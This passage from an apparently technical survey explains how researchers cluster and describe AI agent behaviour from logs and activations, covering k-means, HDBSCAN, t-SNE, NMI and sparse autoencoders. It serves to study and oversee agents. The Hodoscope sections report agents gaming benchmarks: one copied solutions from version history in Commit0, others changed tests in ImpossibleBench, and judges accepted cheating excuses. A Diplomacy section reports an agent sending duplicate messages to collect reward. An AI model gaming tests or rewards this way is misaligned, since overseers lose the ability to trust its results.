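Here xᵢ is a vector and μᵢ is the centre of its group. In the example, J ends at 2.5. The algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution. Suppose four runs lie at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). The best two groups are the left pair and the right pair, with an inertia of 1. If both starting centres are on the left, k-means groups the two lower corners together and the two upper corners together, and stops with an inertia of 9. Researchers therefore run it from many starting points and keep the best result.

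K-means also assigns every vector to a cluster, even an outlier. If we add a sixth run, with 30 edits, to the first example, the best solution puts that run in its own cluster and groups the other five together.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions with sparse space between them, and it can leave vectors unassigned.

1. For each vector, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This *core distance* is small in a dense region and large in a sparse one.
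2. Replace the distance between two vectors a and b with the largest of three numbers: the core distance of a, the core distance of b, and the ordinary distance between them. This moves isolated vectors further away from everything else.
3. Join all the vectors into one tree, using links with the smallest possible total length.
4. Remove the links one by one, starting with the longest, so that the tree falls apart. When a piece splits into two parts that both reach a minimum size, they count as new clusters. Smaller fragments simply drop out.
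5. Keep the clusters that hold together over the widest range of distances. Any vector outside them is *noise*.

With a minimum cluster size of two, HDBSCAN puts the runs with 1, 2 and 3 edits in one cluster and those with 10 and 11 in another, and marks the sixth run, with 30 edits, as noise.

Researchers can choose how to handle the noise. Gill and colleagues used HDBSCAN to turn the steps of each task into a set of discrete states, and collected the unassigned steps in one extra state. A run then becomes a path through these states. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) clustered segments of trajectories with a related density-based method. Many segments were labelled as noise, so they moved each one into the cluster with the nearest members. Every segment then belongs to a cluster, but each cluster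 may include segments that were originally too isolated to be assigned to any.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Inertia always falls as K grows, and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. Researchers often look for an *elbow*, the value of K after which adding clusters reduces inertia only slightly. For the five runs above, the lowest possible inertia is 89.2 with one cluster, 2.5 with two and 1.0 with three, so the elbow is at two.

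The elbow method can be a poor guide to the number of clusters. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) used it on the answers of an agent that decides whether to grant access requests. It gave five clusters, with 58, 37, 1, 1 and 1 members. Only the two large clusters were useful groups, and the analysis ignored the other three.

Another measure is the *silhouette score*, which compares each vector's own cluster with the next nearest one:

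S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from the vector to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. For the run with 3 edits, a is 1.5 and b is 7.5, so S is 0.8. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none. The Caliński–Harabasz score similarly compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) used it to choose the number of clusters for logs of the video game StarCraft II. Neither score is defined for a single cluster, so researchers can't use either to show that the data has no groups.

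*Hierarchical clustering* postpones the choice of K, the number of clusters. It starts with every trajectory in its own cluster and keeps merging the two nearest clusters until one is left. The researcher then sets the largest distance at which two clusters still count as one. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applied three such cut-offs, at 10%, 20% and 30% of the largest merging distance, to runs in which simulated agents failed. It found three or four "behavioural patterns", depending on the cut-off, in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. For the walking robot Walker2D, it found hundreds even at 30%. A count of an agent's behaviours therefore means little without the cut-off. HDBSCAN doesn't need K, but its minimum cluster size affects the count in much the same way.

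### Groups that exist only in the plot

People usually inspect clusters in a two-dimensional plot, and the most common way to draw one is t-SNE. For each vector i, t-SNE calculates how strongly every other vector j counts as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors and σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The program then arranges points on a page so that their neighbourhoods match these values as closely as possible.

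*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that adding a constant C to every squared distance in this formula leaves the plot unchanged. The constant multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the distance is 1 between vectors in the same group and 3 between vectors in different groups, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score falls to 0.004, so the groups have practically disappeared, but t-SNE still draws them as clearly as before.

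There is a proof that any t-SNE plot, even one with perfectly separated groups, could come from data with almost no groups. The proof requires data with about as many dimensions as points, and vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers come closer to that than most data. t-SNE can also hide real groups. In one experiment, adding a single point in the middle of the data made two real groups vanish from the plot. Earlier theory guarantees that round, well-separated groups show up in the plot, so t-SNE is a reasonable way to find possible groups to check. The check, such as a silhouette score, should use the original vectors.

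The proof doesn't cover other methods of reducing dimensions, such as UMAP and PaCMAP, but these can also change the clusters. Remman and Lekkas found 17 clusters in the activations of a MountainCar policy, which have 64 numbers per step, and 42 after PaCMAP had reduced the 64 numbers to 13. They reasonably preferred the 42, because some of the 17 mixed distinct behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. But they had also tuned PaCMAP by choosing the setting whose plot separated the data most clearly, which favours finding many groups whether or not the policy has them.

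### Measuring agreement with labels

*Normalised mutual information*, or NMI, measures how much a vector's cluster reveals about its label. It uses entropy, the average uncertainty in bits:

H(L) = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

The *mutual information* I(C; L) is the amount by which knowing the cluster C reduces the uncertainty about the label L:

I(C; L) = Σ p(c, l) log₂ [ p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l)) ]

Dividing by the average of the two entropies puts the result between 0 and 1:

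NMI = 2 I(C; L) / (H(C) + H(L))

Suppose an algorithm sorts 80 runs of a coding agent into two clusters. For each run, we know which repository the agent worked on and whether it ran the tests before its first edit.

| | Repository A | Repository B | Tested first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Knowing the cluster removes all the uncertainty about the repository, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Both entropies are also 1 bit, so NMI is 1. Every combination of cluster and behaviour has a probability of 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, so each logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and NMI is 0. The clusters only separate the repositories, but they could still have an excellent silhouette score, and a language model asked to name them might well choose names that sound like behaviours.

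NMI falls quickly as the match between clusters and labels gets worse. If each cluster had 30 runs of one behaviour and 10 of the other, NMI would be 0.19. It can also be too high when there are many clusters and few runs. With eight runs and two equally common labels, putting every run in its own cluster gives an NMI of 0.5.

### Joint and individual behaviour

Several agents acting together raise a further problem, because a group can behave in a way that no single agent's actions reveal. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, built an observer model called MOHBA for such logs. It learns one vector g for what the agents do together and one vector zᵢ for each agent i. Training maximises

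E[Σ log π(aᵢₜ | sₜ, zᵢ)] − β E[ Σᵢ KL(q(zᵢ|τ) ‖ p(zᵢ|g)) + KL(q(g|τ) ‖ p(g)) ]

The first term trains the model to reproduce agent i's action aᵢₜ from the situation sₜ and that agent's own vector. The KL terms measure how far one distribution is from another. One keeps the vector that the encoder q infers from the trajectory τ close to what the joint vector would predict, which links the two levels. The other keeps the joint vector close to a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, which encourages clusters. β sets the weight of both KL terms. Training uses no rewards and no information about which policy produced which log.

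In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and they earned a reward unless both chose B. Each agent's vectors formed two clusters, one per region. The joint vectors formed three clusters, one for each rewarded combination, rather than one for each of the four possible combinations. In one training run, the joint behaviour kept switching. The individual vectors showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept switching between them.

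Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared MOHBA with a version that has only the joint vector. In a game where three agents choose which hill to climb, MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, against 6.9 for the simpler version. When k-means grouped the trajectories, the clusters were about equally tight, with an average distance from the cluster's mean trajectory of 0.17 for MOHBA and 0.18 for the simpler version. The individual vectors therefore improved the prediction of actions but did not noticeably improve the joint clusters.

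They then tried MOHBA on hide-and-seek, using four saved versions of the agents that people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". The clusters seemed to match these labels well, although the model had never seen them. However, they judged the match from a coloured plot, and each label describes a version of the agents rather than a particular run. The versions could also differ in many habits that their labels don't mention, and any of these could have separated the clusters.

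### Tracing a decision to past runs

Clusters can also help explain where an agent's behaviour came from. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed collection of old logs. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, wanted to know which of those logs were responsible for a given decision. Retraining the agent without each possible set of trajectories would take far too long, so they worked with clusters:

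1. Run each trajectory through a sequence model and average the outputs into one trajectory embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings with X-means, a version of k-means that chooses K itself.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent on all the data except that cluster.
4. Show the new agents the situation in question, and find those whose action differs most from the original agent's.
5. If several are tied, choose the cluster whose removal changed the data least, as measured by a single embedding of the whole dataset.

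They tested the method on a small grid world with 60 trajectories, the submarine game Seaquest with 717, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 1,000. They first cut the longer Seaquest and HalfCheetah trajectories into pieces of 30 and 25 steps, respectively. X-means produced 10 clusters for the grid world, 8 for Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah. They described the clusters with phrases such as "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen".

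Step 3 is a real intervention because it involves changing the training data and observing the result. But a changed action doesn't show that the cluster is a coherent behaviour, because removing the same number of random trajectories might change the action too. Testing that would be a useful control.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* and tested four of its claims. They found partial support for three: that agents trained on less data have lower estimates of total reward from the start, that trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern, and that a decision can depend on trajectories far from the agent's current position. They couldn't confirm the fourth, that people can correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

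The claim about clusters held up only in the grid world. In Seaquest, only one of the three behaviours described in the original paper appeared. An apparent pattern in trajectory length also disappeared with more data. The method may still find influential data, but the cluster names are much less certain. A later framework, *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attributes decisions to shorter stretches of behaviour instead of whole trajectories, which at least avoids giving one name to a run in which the agent did several things.

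### Clusters in a model's reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the agreement between clusters and labels instead of judging it by eye. The study followed the language model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The vectors are activations from the acting model itself, not from an observer reading its logs, and they represent sentences of its reasoning rather than actions.

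They averaged the activations from one layer over each sentence, took a sample of 25,000 sentences, and reduced the vectors from 2,880 numbers to 100. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned, so they used k-means with 12 clusters, which assigns every sentence. Most of these sentences evidently don't lie in well-separated dense groups, so k-means must have drawn many of its borders through continuous regions.

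The model gpt-oss-20b labelled each sentence as reading the grid, solving, checking, or concluding. The NMI between labels and clusters was 0.131 on 20,366 sentences. This agreement is weak, though with so many sentences chance can't explain it. Two equally common labels and two equal clusters would give the same score if they matched on about 71% of sentences. Okcu and colleagues therefore number the clusters instead of naming them after behaviours.

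The clusters were still informative about the model's decisions. At many points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move immediately. They defined *commitment* as the point after which this choice never changed. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model committed, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. They compared similar positions because commitment usually comes around the middle of the reasoning, so a cluster of typical mid-reasoning sentences would otherwise look important. Cluster 10 was also 1.64 times as common as expected where the model changed its preferred move, whether the new move was better or worse.

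### Are the clusters wrong, or the labels?

An NMI of 0.131 could mean that the clusters are meaningless, but there are other explanations.

The number of clusters limits the NMI score. Suppose there are 12 equally large clusters and four equally common labels, and each label covers exactly three clusters. Each cluster then determines the label, but NMI is only 4/(3.58 + 2), or 0.72, because the clusters divide the data more finely than the labels do.

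Wrong labels would lower NMI much further, from 0.72 to 0.28 in this example if a quarter of them were wrong at random. Okcu and colleagues' labels are wrong about this often. When checked against 152 sentences that they had labelled themselves, the model's labels were right for 91% of the sentences it marked as concluding, 78% for solving, 73% for reading the grid and only 32% for checking. The measured NMI should therefore be compared with about 0.3 rather than a perfect score of 1. It is less than half of 0.3, which suggests that unreliable labels account for a good part of the disagreement but not all of it.

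The rest probably reflects a real difference in what the clusters and the labels describe. K-means groups vectors mainly by whatever varies most between them. For a sentence about a grid, that could be the direction of a move, the part of the grid or the wording. A label such as "solving" may correspond to a small difference in the vectors that has little effect on the distances between them.

A probe can help distinguish these cases. If it can predict the label from the same vectors on new runs, the vectors contain the property and the clusters reflect a different one, so neither the clusters nor the labels are wrong. If the probe fails even though people apply the labels consistently, the vectors may not represent the property, or not in a form the probe can detect. If people disagree about the labels, a low NMI is very weak evidence about the clusters. In every case, it makes sense to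 also calculate the clusters' NMI with the task, the position in the run and the length of the text, since a high score on one of these would explain the clusters.

### Routes to success and failure

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) turns the clusters from many robot runs into a single map of how one behaviour leads to another. The method averages the robot controller's own embeddings over short windows of time, reduces them with UMAP and applies k-means. Consecutive windows in the same cluster become one segment, so each run becomes a sequence of behaviours that ends in success or failure. A model that can interpret images then captions each cluster.

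Arrows on the map show which behaviours follow which. The weight of the arrow from u to v is the share of departures from u that went to v:

w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σₓ count(u → x)

Each behaviour also has a success rate, the share of runs containing it that succeeded. A frequent behaviour with a low success rate is a good place to look for problems.

The map can show routes that no robot took, because it records only the current behaviour and not how the robot got there. Suppose one run goes from A to C and succeeds, and another goes from B to C and fails. The weights give the route from A through C to failure a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, although it never happened. Bauer and colleagues offer a tree as an alternative, which keeps runs with different histories apart but grows much larger.

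Eighteen participants studied 60 runs of each of three tasks to decide which new demonstrations would improve the robot most. They used the map for one task, videos for another, and their choice of the two for the third, for which 16 chose the map. Participants rated the effort 37.6% lower and the time pressure 40.3% lower with the map than with videos.

Their decisions were about equally good either way. Bauer and colleagues had retrained the robot on each possible choice beforehand, so they could calculate how far each decision fell short of the best one, and they found no reliable difference. In the cooking task, though, none of the choices significantly affected the robot's success, so that task was a weak test of decision quality. The study is good evidence that the map saves effort, but not that it helps people find failures they would miss in the videos.

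The clusters also helped estimate how much of a task a robot had completed. If one behaviour takes up 20% of a typical successful run and the next takes 30%, a robot halfway through the second has completed 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 35%. On 43 datasets, this method had an average error of 0.072, compared with 0.155 for a neural network trained on the same embeddings. The method requires the end time of each segment, so it works only on finished runs.

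The clusters matched the robots' subtasks poorly. Bauer and colleagues used the moments when the gripper opened or closed as approximate subtask boundaries, and counted a segment as correct if it overlapped strongly with one defined by those boundaries. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false segments, the controller's embeddings scored 0.16 with UMAP and 0.26 without any reduction. Bauer and colleagues kept UMAP because its maps were easier to read. The difference is uncertain with only three datasets, but it suggests that the most readable clusters may not be the most accurate.

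### When to call a cluster a behaviour

A cluster should at least reappear when the analysis is repeated. Researchers can run the algorithm from other starting points, use a different half of the runs, or retrain the observer model from other random weights, and then calculate the NMI between the old clusters and the new ones. A cluster that appears with only one random seed shouldn't be named as a behaviour. Stability isn't enough to show that a cluster is a behaviour, because the two repositories in the example above would produce the same clusters every time.

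A cluster that reflects more than the task should contain runs from several tasks and reappear in tasks left out of the clustering. Subtracting each task's average vector before clustering can help remove the task's influence, much as Zhao and colleagues subtracted task and harness effects from their behavioural features. This can also remove real differences in behaviour, for instance if a difficult task makes every agent test more often, so it is worth looking at the clusters both with and without the subtraction.

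The name of an agent's framework, the software that runs the agent, can also mislead readers about its behaviour. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) grouped 126 combinations of language model and framework by their behaviour instead of by the framework's name. With one framework, weak models stopped after short sequences while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns.

Agreement with labels counts as evidence only if the labels played no part in making or naming the clusters. If a language model names a cluster from a few examples and then uses that name to label the other members, the agreement is circular. Examining each cluster separately also helps. A cluster that consists almost entirely of a rare behaviour, such as deleting a failing test, might barely raise the overall normalised mutual information (NMI) but still be the most useful cluster to someone looking for that behaviour.

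Finally, cluster membership should predict something that the algorithm didn't use, better than simple alternatives such as run length. The robot clusters pass this test for progress but not for outcomes. When Bauer and colleagues used the final progress estimate to predict success, the AUROC was 0.802, practically the same as the neural network's 0.804. Pairs of neighbouring states that Gill and colleagues made with HDBSCAN predicted success better than Precog-RM in one case, GPT-5-mini's function-calling runs. But they made a separate set of states for each task, so it is impossible to tell whether any of those states would recur in another task.

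## Putting regions and features into words

To describe a cluster or any other region of a vector space, a person or a language model reads some of the steps whose vectors lie there. For a direction, they can read the steps whose vectors lie furthest along it. They then write a sentence that fits those steps, such as "runs the tests after each edit".

A description can fit a cluster and still be false, as when the cluster only separates repositories but its name sounds like a behaviour. A description can also be true but useless. "Reads files before editing them" may describe a region correctly, but it won't distinguish agents if nearly all of them do it. *AgentHabit* (2026) checked for this problem by measuring how much its behavioural labels varied across 408 new trajectories from 17 held-out tasks.

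### Comparing one group of logs with another

One way to avoid useless descriptions is to look only at what sets one group of logs apart from others. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that does this for individual actions, to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for and that language models can miss. In one case, a coding agent had looked up the official solution in a project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6 described this as "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only when the researchers described the exploit to it.

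In a short post, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), they add that model judges often accept an agent's justification for cheating. Hodoscope therefore leaves the judgement to a person, and only helps that person choose what to read:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its probable reason. The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files, functions and libraries, and to describe failed actions as failed.
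2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers.
3. t-SNE arranges the vectors in a two-dimensional plot. The program first duplicates actions from the smaller groups, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
4. For each group, the program estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the plot.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colours the plot by the difference. Red areas are those where the chosen group has more than its share of actions.
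6. A person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions.

The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. Without the summaries, two searches for a function in different projects would lie far apart only because the projects use different names.

### The density difference

To estimate a group's density, the program places a small bell-shaped bump on each of its actions and averages the bumps. The height of the result at a point p is f̂(p), and the density difference for group g is

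Δ_g(p) = f̂_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f̂_g′(p)

where K is the number of groups and the sum covers every group g′ except g. Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Part of the plot | Group A | Group B | Group C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Searching the version history | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 |
| The same, if B also does it often | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |

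Running the tests is group A's most common activity, but the difference is zero because the other groups do it just as much. The last row shows a weakness of the method. A form of misbehaviour stands out less when more groups share it, and the difference would be zero if all of them did it equally.

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. The first action on it is the one with the largest density difference. After that, the program keeps adding the action with the highest score:

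score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × (distance from xᵢ to the nearest action already on the list)

Here xᵢ is the action's position in the plot, and w converts the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. The distance keeps the reader from reading twenty near-copies of the same action.

### An exploit in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which coding agents have to rewrite code removed from real software projects. Zhong and colleagues compared the logs of 15 models on it. For MiniMax-M2.5, the plot highlighted a group of actions that searched the version history. The history still contained the original code, and the model had been copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before.

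OpenHands, which develops a coding agent and had run these tests, removed the old history and ran them again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the scores and running times:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before (seconds) | Time after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 | 2,947 |
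| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 | 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 | 2,921 |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, four models lost only two tasks each, and some of that could be chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger. It went from eight tasks to three, and its runs took nearly four times as long, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself.

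### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues also tested Hodoscope on two known problems. The first was in ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by changing the tests. They compared GPT-5's logs on these tasks with its logs on the original, solvable versions. The second was in SWE-bench, where an outdated setup had exposed future fixes to a model called iQuest-Coder-V1.

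For each problem, they measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows averages over ten repetitions, each on a random half of the actions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
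| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and vectors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, looking for actions outside the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a person had to read to find misbehaviour by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The number of actions saved depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. About 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 were clear cases of misbehaviour, so a person reading at random would find one after about six actions anyway. On ImpossibleBench the share was 1.1%, and Hodoscope saved the reader almost 90 actions.

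Comparing groups made little difference on two of the three problems, because the misbehaviour in those logs formed a dense region within its own group and starting with the densest regions was enough. The evidence for subtracting densities therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where the result without the subtraction also varied widely between repetitions. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. They account for most of the cost, which was about $35 for 11,855 actions.

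These figures apply only if the reader starts with the right group. On Commit0, someone who didn't already suspect MiniMax-M2.5 would have had to read a few actions from each of the 15 models. Misbehaviour in only one or two runs may be too rare to form a visible region.

The reader checks the original actions, so a false group in the t-SNE plot mostly wastes time and is unlikely to become a false finding.

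Once people have found a kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to a model judge, but even an accurate description can make a capable judge worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71. But the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, using extended reasoning, fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the share of cheating runs it caught at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led it to search too narrowly for the same tricks.

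### Sparse autoencoders

Hodoscope describes regions of a plot. To describe directions in a model's hidden states, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z belongs to one *feature*. The entry's value is the feature's *activation*, and the matching column of W₂ is the feature's direction in the space of hidden states. Training minimises

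L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activations to encourage the network to use few features at a time.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild x from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, for a total activation of 7. It can also use 5 units of the third feature alone. Both are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty. If many hidden states point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), having a separate feature for that direction lowers the penalty for all of them. Researchers hope that such recurring directions correspond to something a person can name.

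In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had an observer model, Llama 3.3 70B, read texts from many sources and applied a sparse autoencoder with about 61,500 labelled features to its activations. A language model labels each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't, then describing what the first ten have in common. The team compared two collections of text by counting how often each feature was active in each one. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did, by 20 percentage points according to a model judge. Asking a language model to find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much.

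### Good descriptions of random features

In the standard test of a feature's description, one language model writes the description and another uses it to guess which new texts activate the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used this test with 100 texts per feature. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

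"Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves some room for learning, since up to 0.6 of a direction's length can be at right angles to its starting point. But in a stricter version, the team also froze the weights that determine which texts activate each feature at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions used for rebuilding. About 30% of those features still scored above 0.7.

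A separate test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. In many settings, autoencoders trained on these random models got description scores similar to those for trained models. Random weights preserve some of the text's structure, so a description can be right about the texts without showing that the model learned anything.

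This is a smaller problem for someone who wants to describe logs and doesn't care what the observer model has learned. But they still need a feature to activate reliably when the behaviour occurs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activated each feature. Of the 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

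The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain why some failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of those that failed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. A feature labelled "the agent admits a mistake" may therefore miss many admissions, which would make a count based on it too low. Larger autoencoders had less reliable features on average.

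### Reading the logs of a Diplomacy player

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a sparse autoencoder to find out how an agent's behaviour changed during training. The agent, based on the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B, played France in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory and negotiate by message. It learned by reinforcement learning over 25 training steps, each with a new batch of games. The main analysis covered 900 games from a run in which the agent improved:

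1. A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, read each log in overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. A sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features recorded up to 100 of the most active features for each token.
2. The researchers kept only the activations on the agent's own text, leaving out instructions, tool responses and updates about the game.
3. They combined each feature's activations over a game into one number, for example the sum or the maximum.
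4. They correlated this number with the training step.
5. A language model described the features with the strongest correlations and rated how interesting each one was. The researchers dropped those that scored below 3 out of 5.
6. A language model grouped features that had similar descriptions and changed in the same direction. It then wrote one hypothesis for each group, or *meta-feature*.

One of the correlations they used was Spearman's, which compares ranks instead of the values themselves:

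ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks in pair i. Suppose a feature's totals at five successive training steps are 2, 3, 9, 8 and 20. Their ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so only the third and fourth are out of place, each by one. This gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Using ranks prevents one game with a huge total from determining the result.

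Single features were often too narrow to be interesting, but grouping them helped. One group of four included features for mentions of Napoleon, royal titles and the word "empire". All four became more active during training, and together they showed that the agent had increasingly taken on the role of an emperor.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues also produced hypotheses without an autoencoder. One language model condensed each log from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined the summaries from each batch. Another used the results to list 14 changes as hypotheses. These were mostly about strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The autoencoder's features captured smaller habits, such as issuing ultimatums or switching to a foreign language.

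Some features led to findings that the researchers could check directly in the logs. The agent got a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature showed that it had started sending duplicates. The agent also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both findings.

In a second training run, the agent failed to improve. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game distinguished the two runs starting at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Findings like these depend little on whether the autoencoder has found the observer model's true features.

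### Testing the hypotheses on experts, judges and players

Most of the hypotheses were harder to verify, so Yan and colleagues tested them in several ways. First, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They marked yes or no for whether each one was helpful and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

Next, three language models acted as judges. They saw two passages of 250 tokens, one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five, and had to choose the later one. They did this once without a hint and once with a hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis passed if it corrected significantly more answers than it made wrong. For example, 12 corrections and 2 new mistakes would be enough, because a useless hint would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.3% of the time.

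Finally, 32 people tried the same task. Each judged five pairs of passages without hints, then the same five with hints. The test covered 18 hypotheses, none of which came from single features.

| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Rated clear by experts | Helped the model judges | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% (3 of 14) | 1 of 6 |
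| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 90% (26 of 29) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% (9 of 20) | not tested |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but they did worst in both prediction tests. The meta-features also did worse with people than with the judges. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly switched to foreign languages improved the judges' accuracy by 34 percentage points, but people given the same hint scored 28 points below the average without hints. The best hint for people was that the agent increasingly claimed territory with phrases like "my territory" and "your domain", which raised accuracy by 52 points.

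A description can be true of a whole training run but of little use for comparing two short passages. Several of the pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. Hypotheses about strategy had a similar problem, because readers can rarely tell from 250 tokens whether a player is taking more risks than before.

The judges' results probably exaggerate how well the meta-features predict training stage. If a hypothesis described an increase, the researchers chose a late passage in which the feature was active but picked the early one at random. A judge who knew that imperial titles should increase could choose the passage with the titles and usually be right, even if the titles were equally common throughout training. When the researchers picked both passages at random, the average gain for features was 7 points, versus 8 with the original method. The selection may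 therefore have had little effect overall, but the researchers gave no separate figure for meta-features.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language model judges can predict another model's behaviour without using the explanation. This seems unlikely to explain the gains here, because without hints the three judges agreed hardly more than by chance (κ = 0.04).

The results for people are uncertain for a different reason. People gave 277 answers in total, about half of them with hints, so each hypothesis had only about eight hinted answers. Even if a hint had no effect, people would get two or fewer of eight right about 17% of the time. The published changes are also all measured against the same overall accuracy of 48%, although some pairs may have been harder than others.

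Some people may also have misread the hints. All three hypotheses about a decrease did badly, with accuracies of 25%, 20% and 0%. Someone told that tool errors decrease should choose the passage without errors as the later one, which is easy to get backwards. The study is good evidence that expert approval doesn't make a description useful for prediction, but weak evidence that any particular description does harm.

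### Acting on a description

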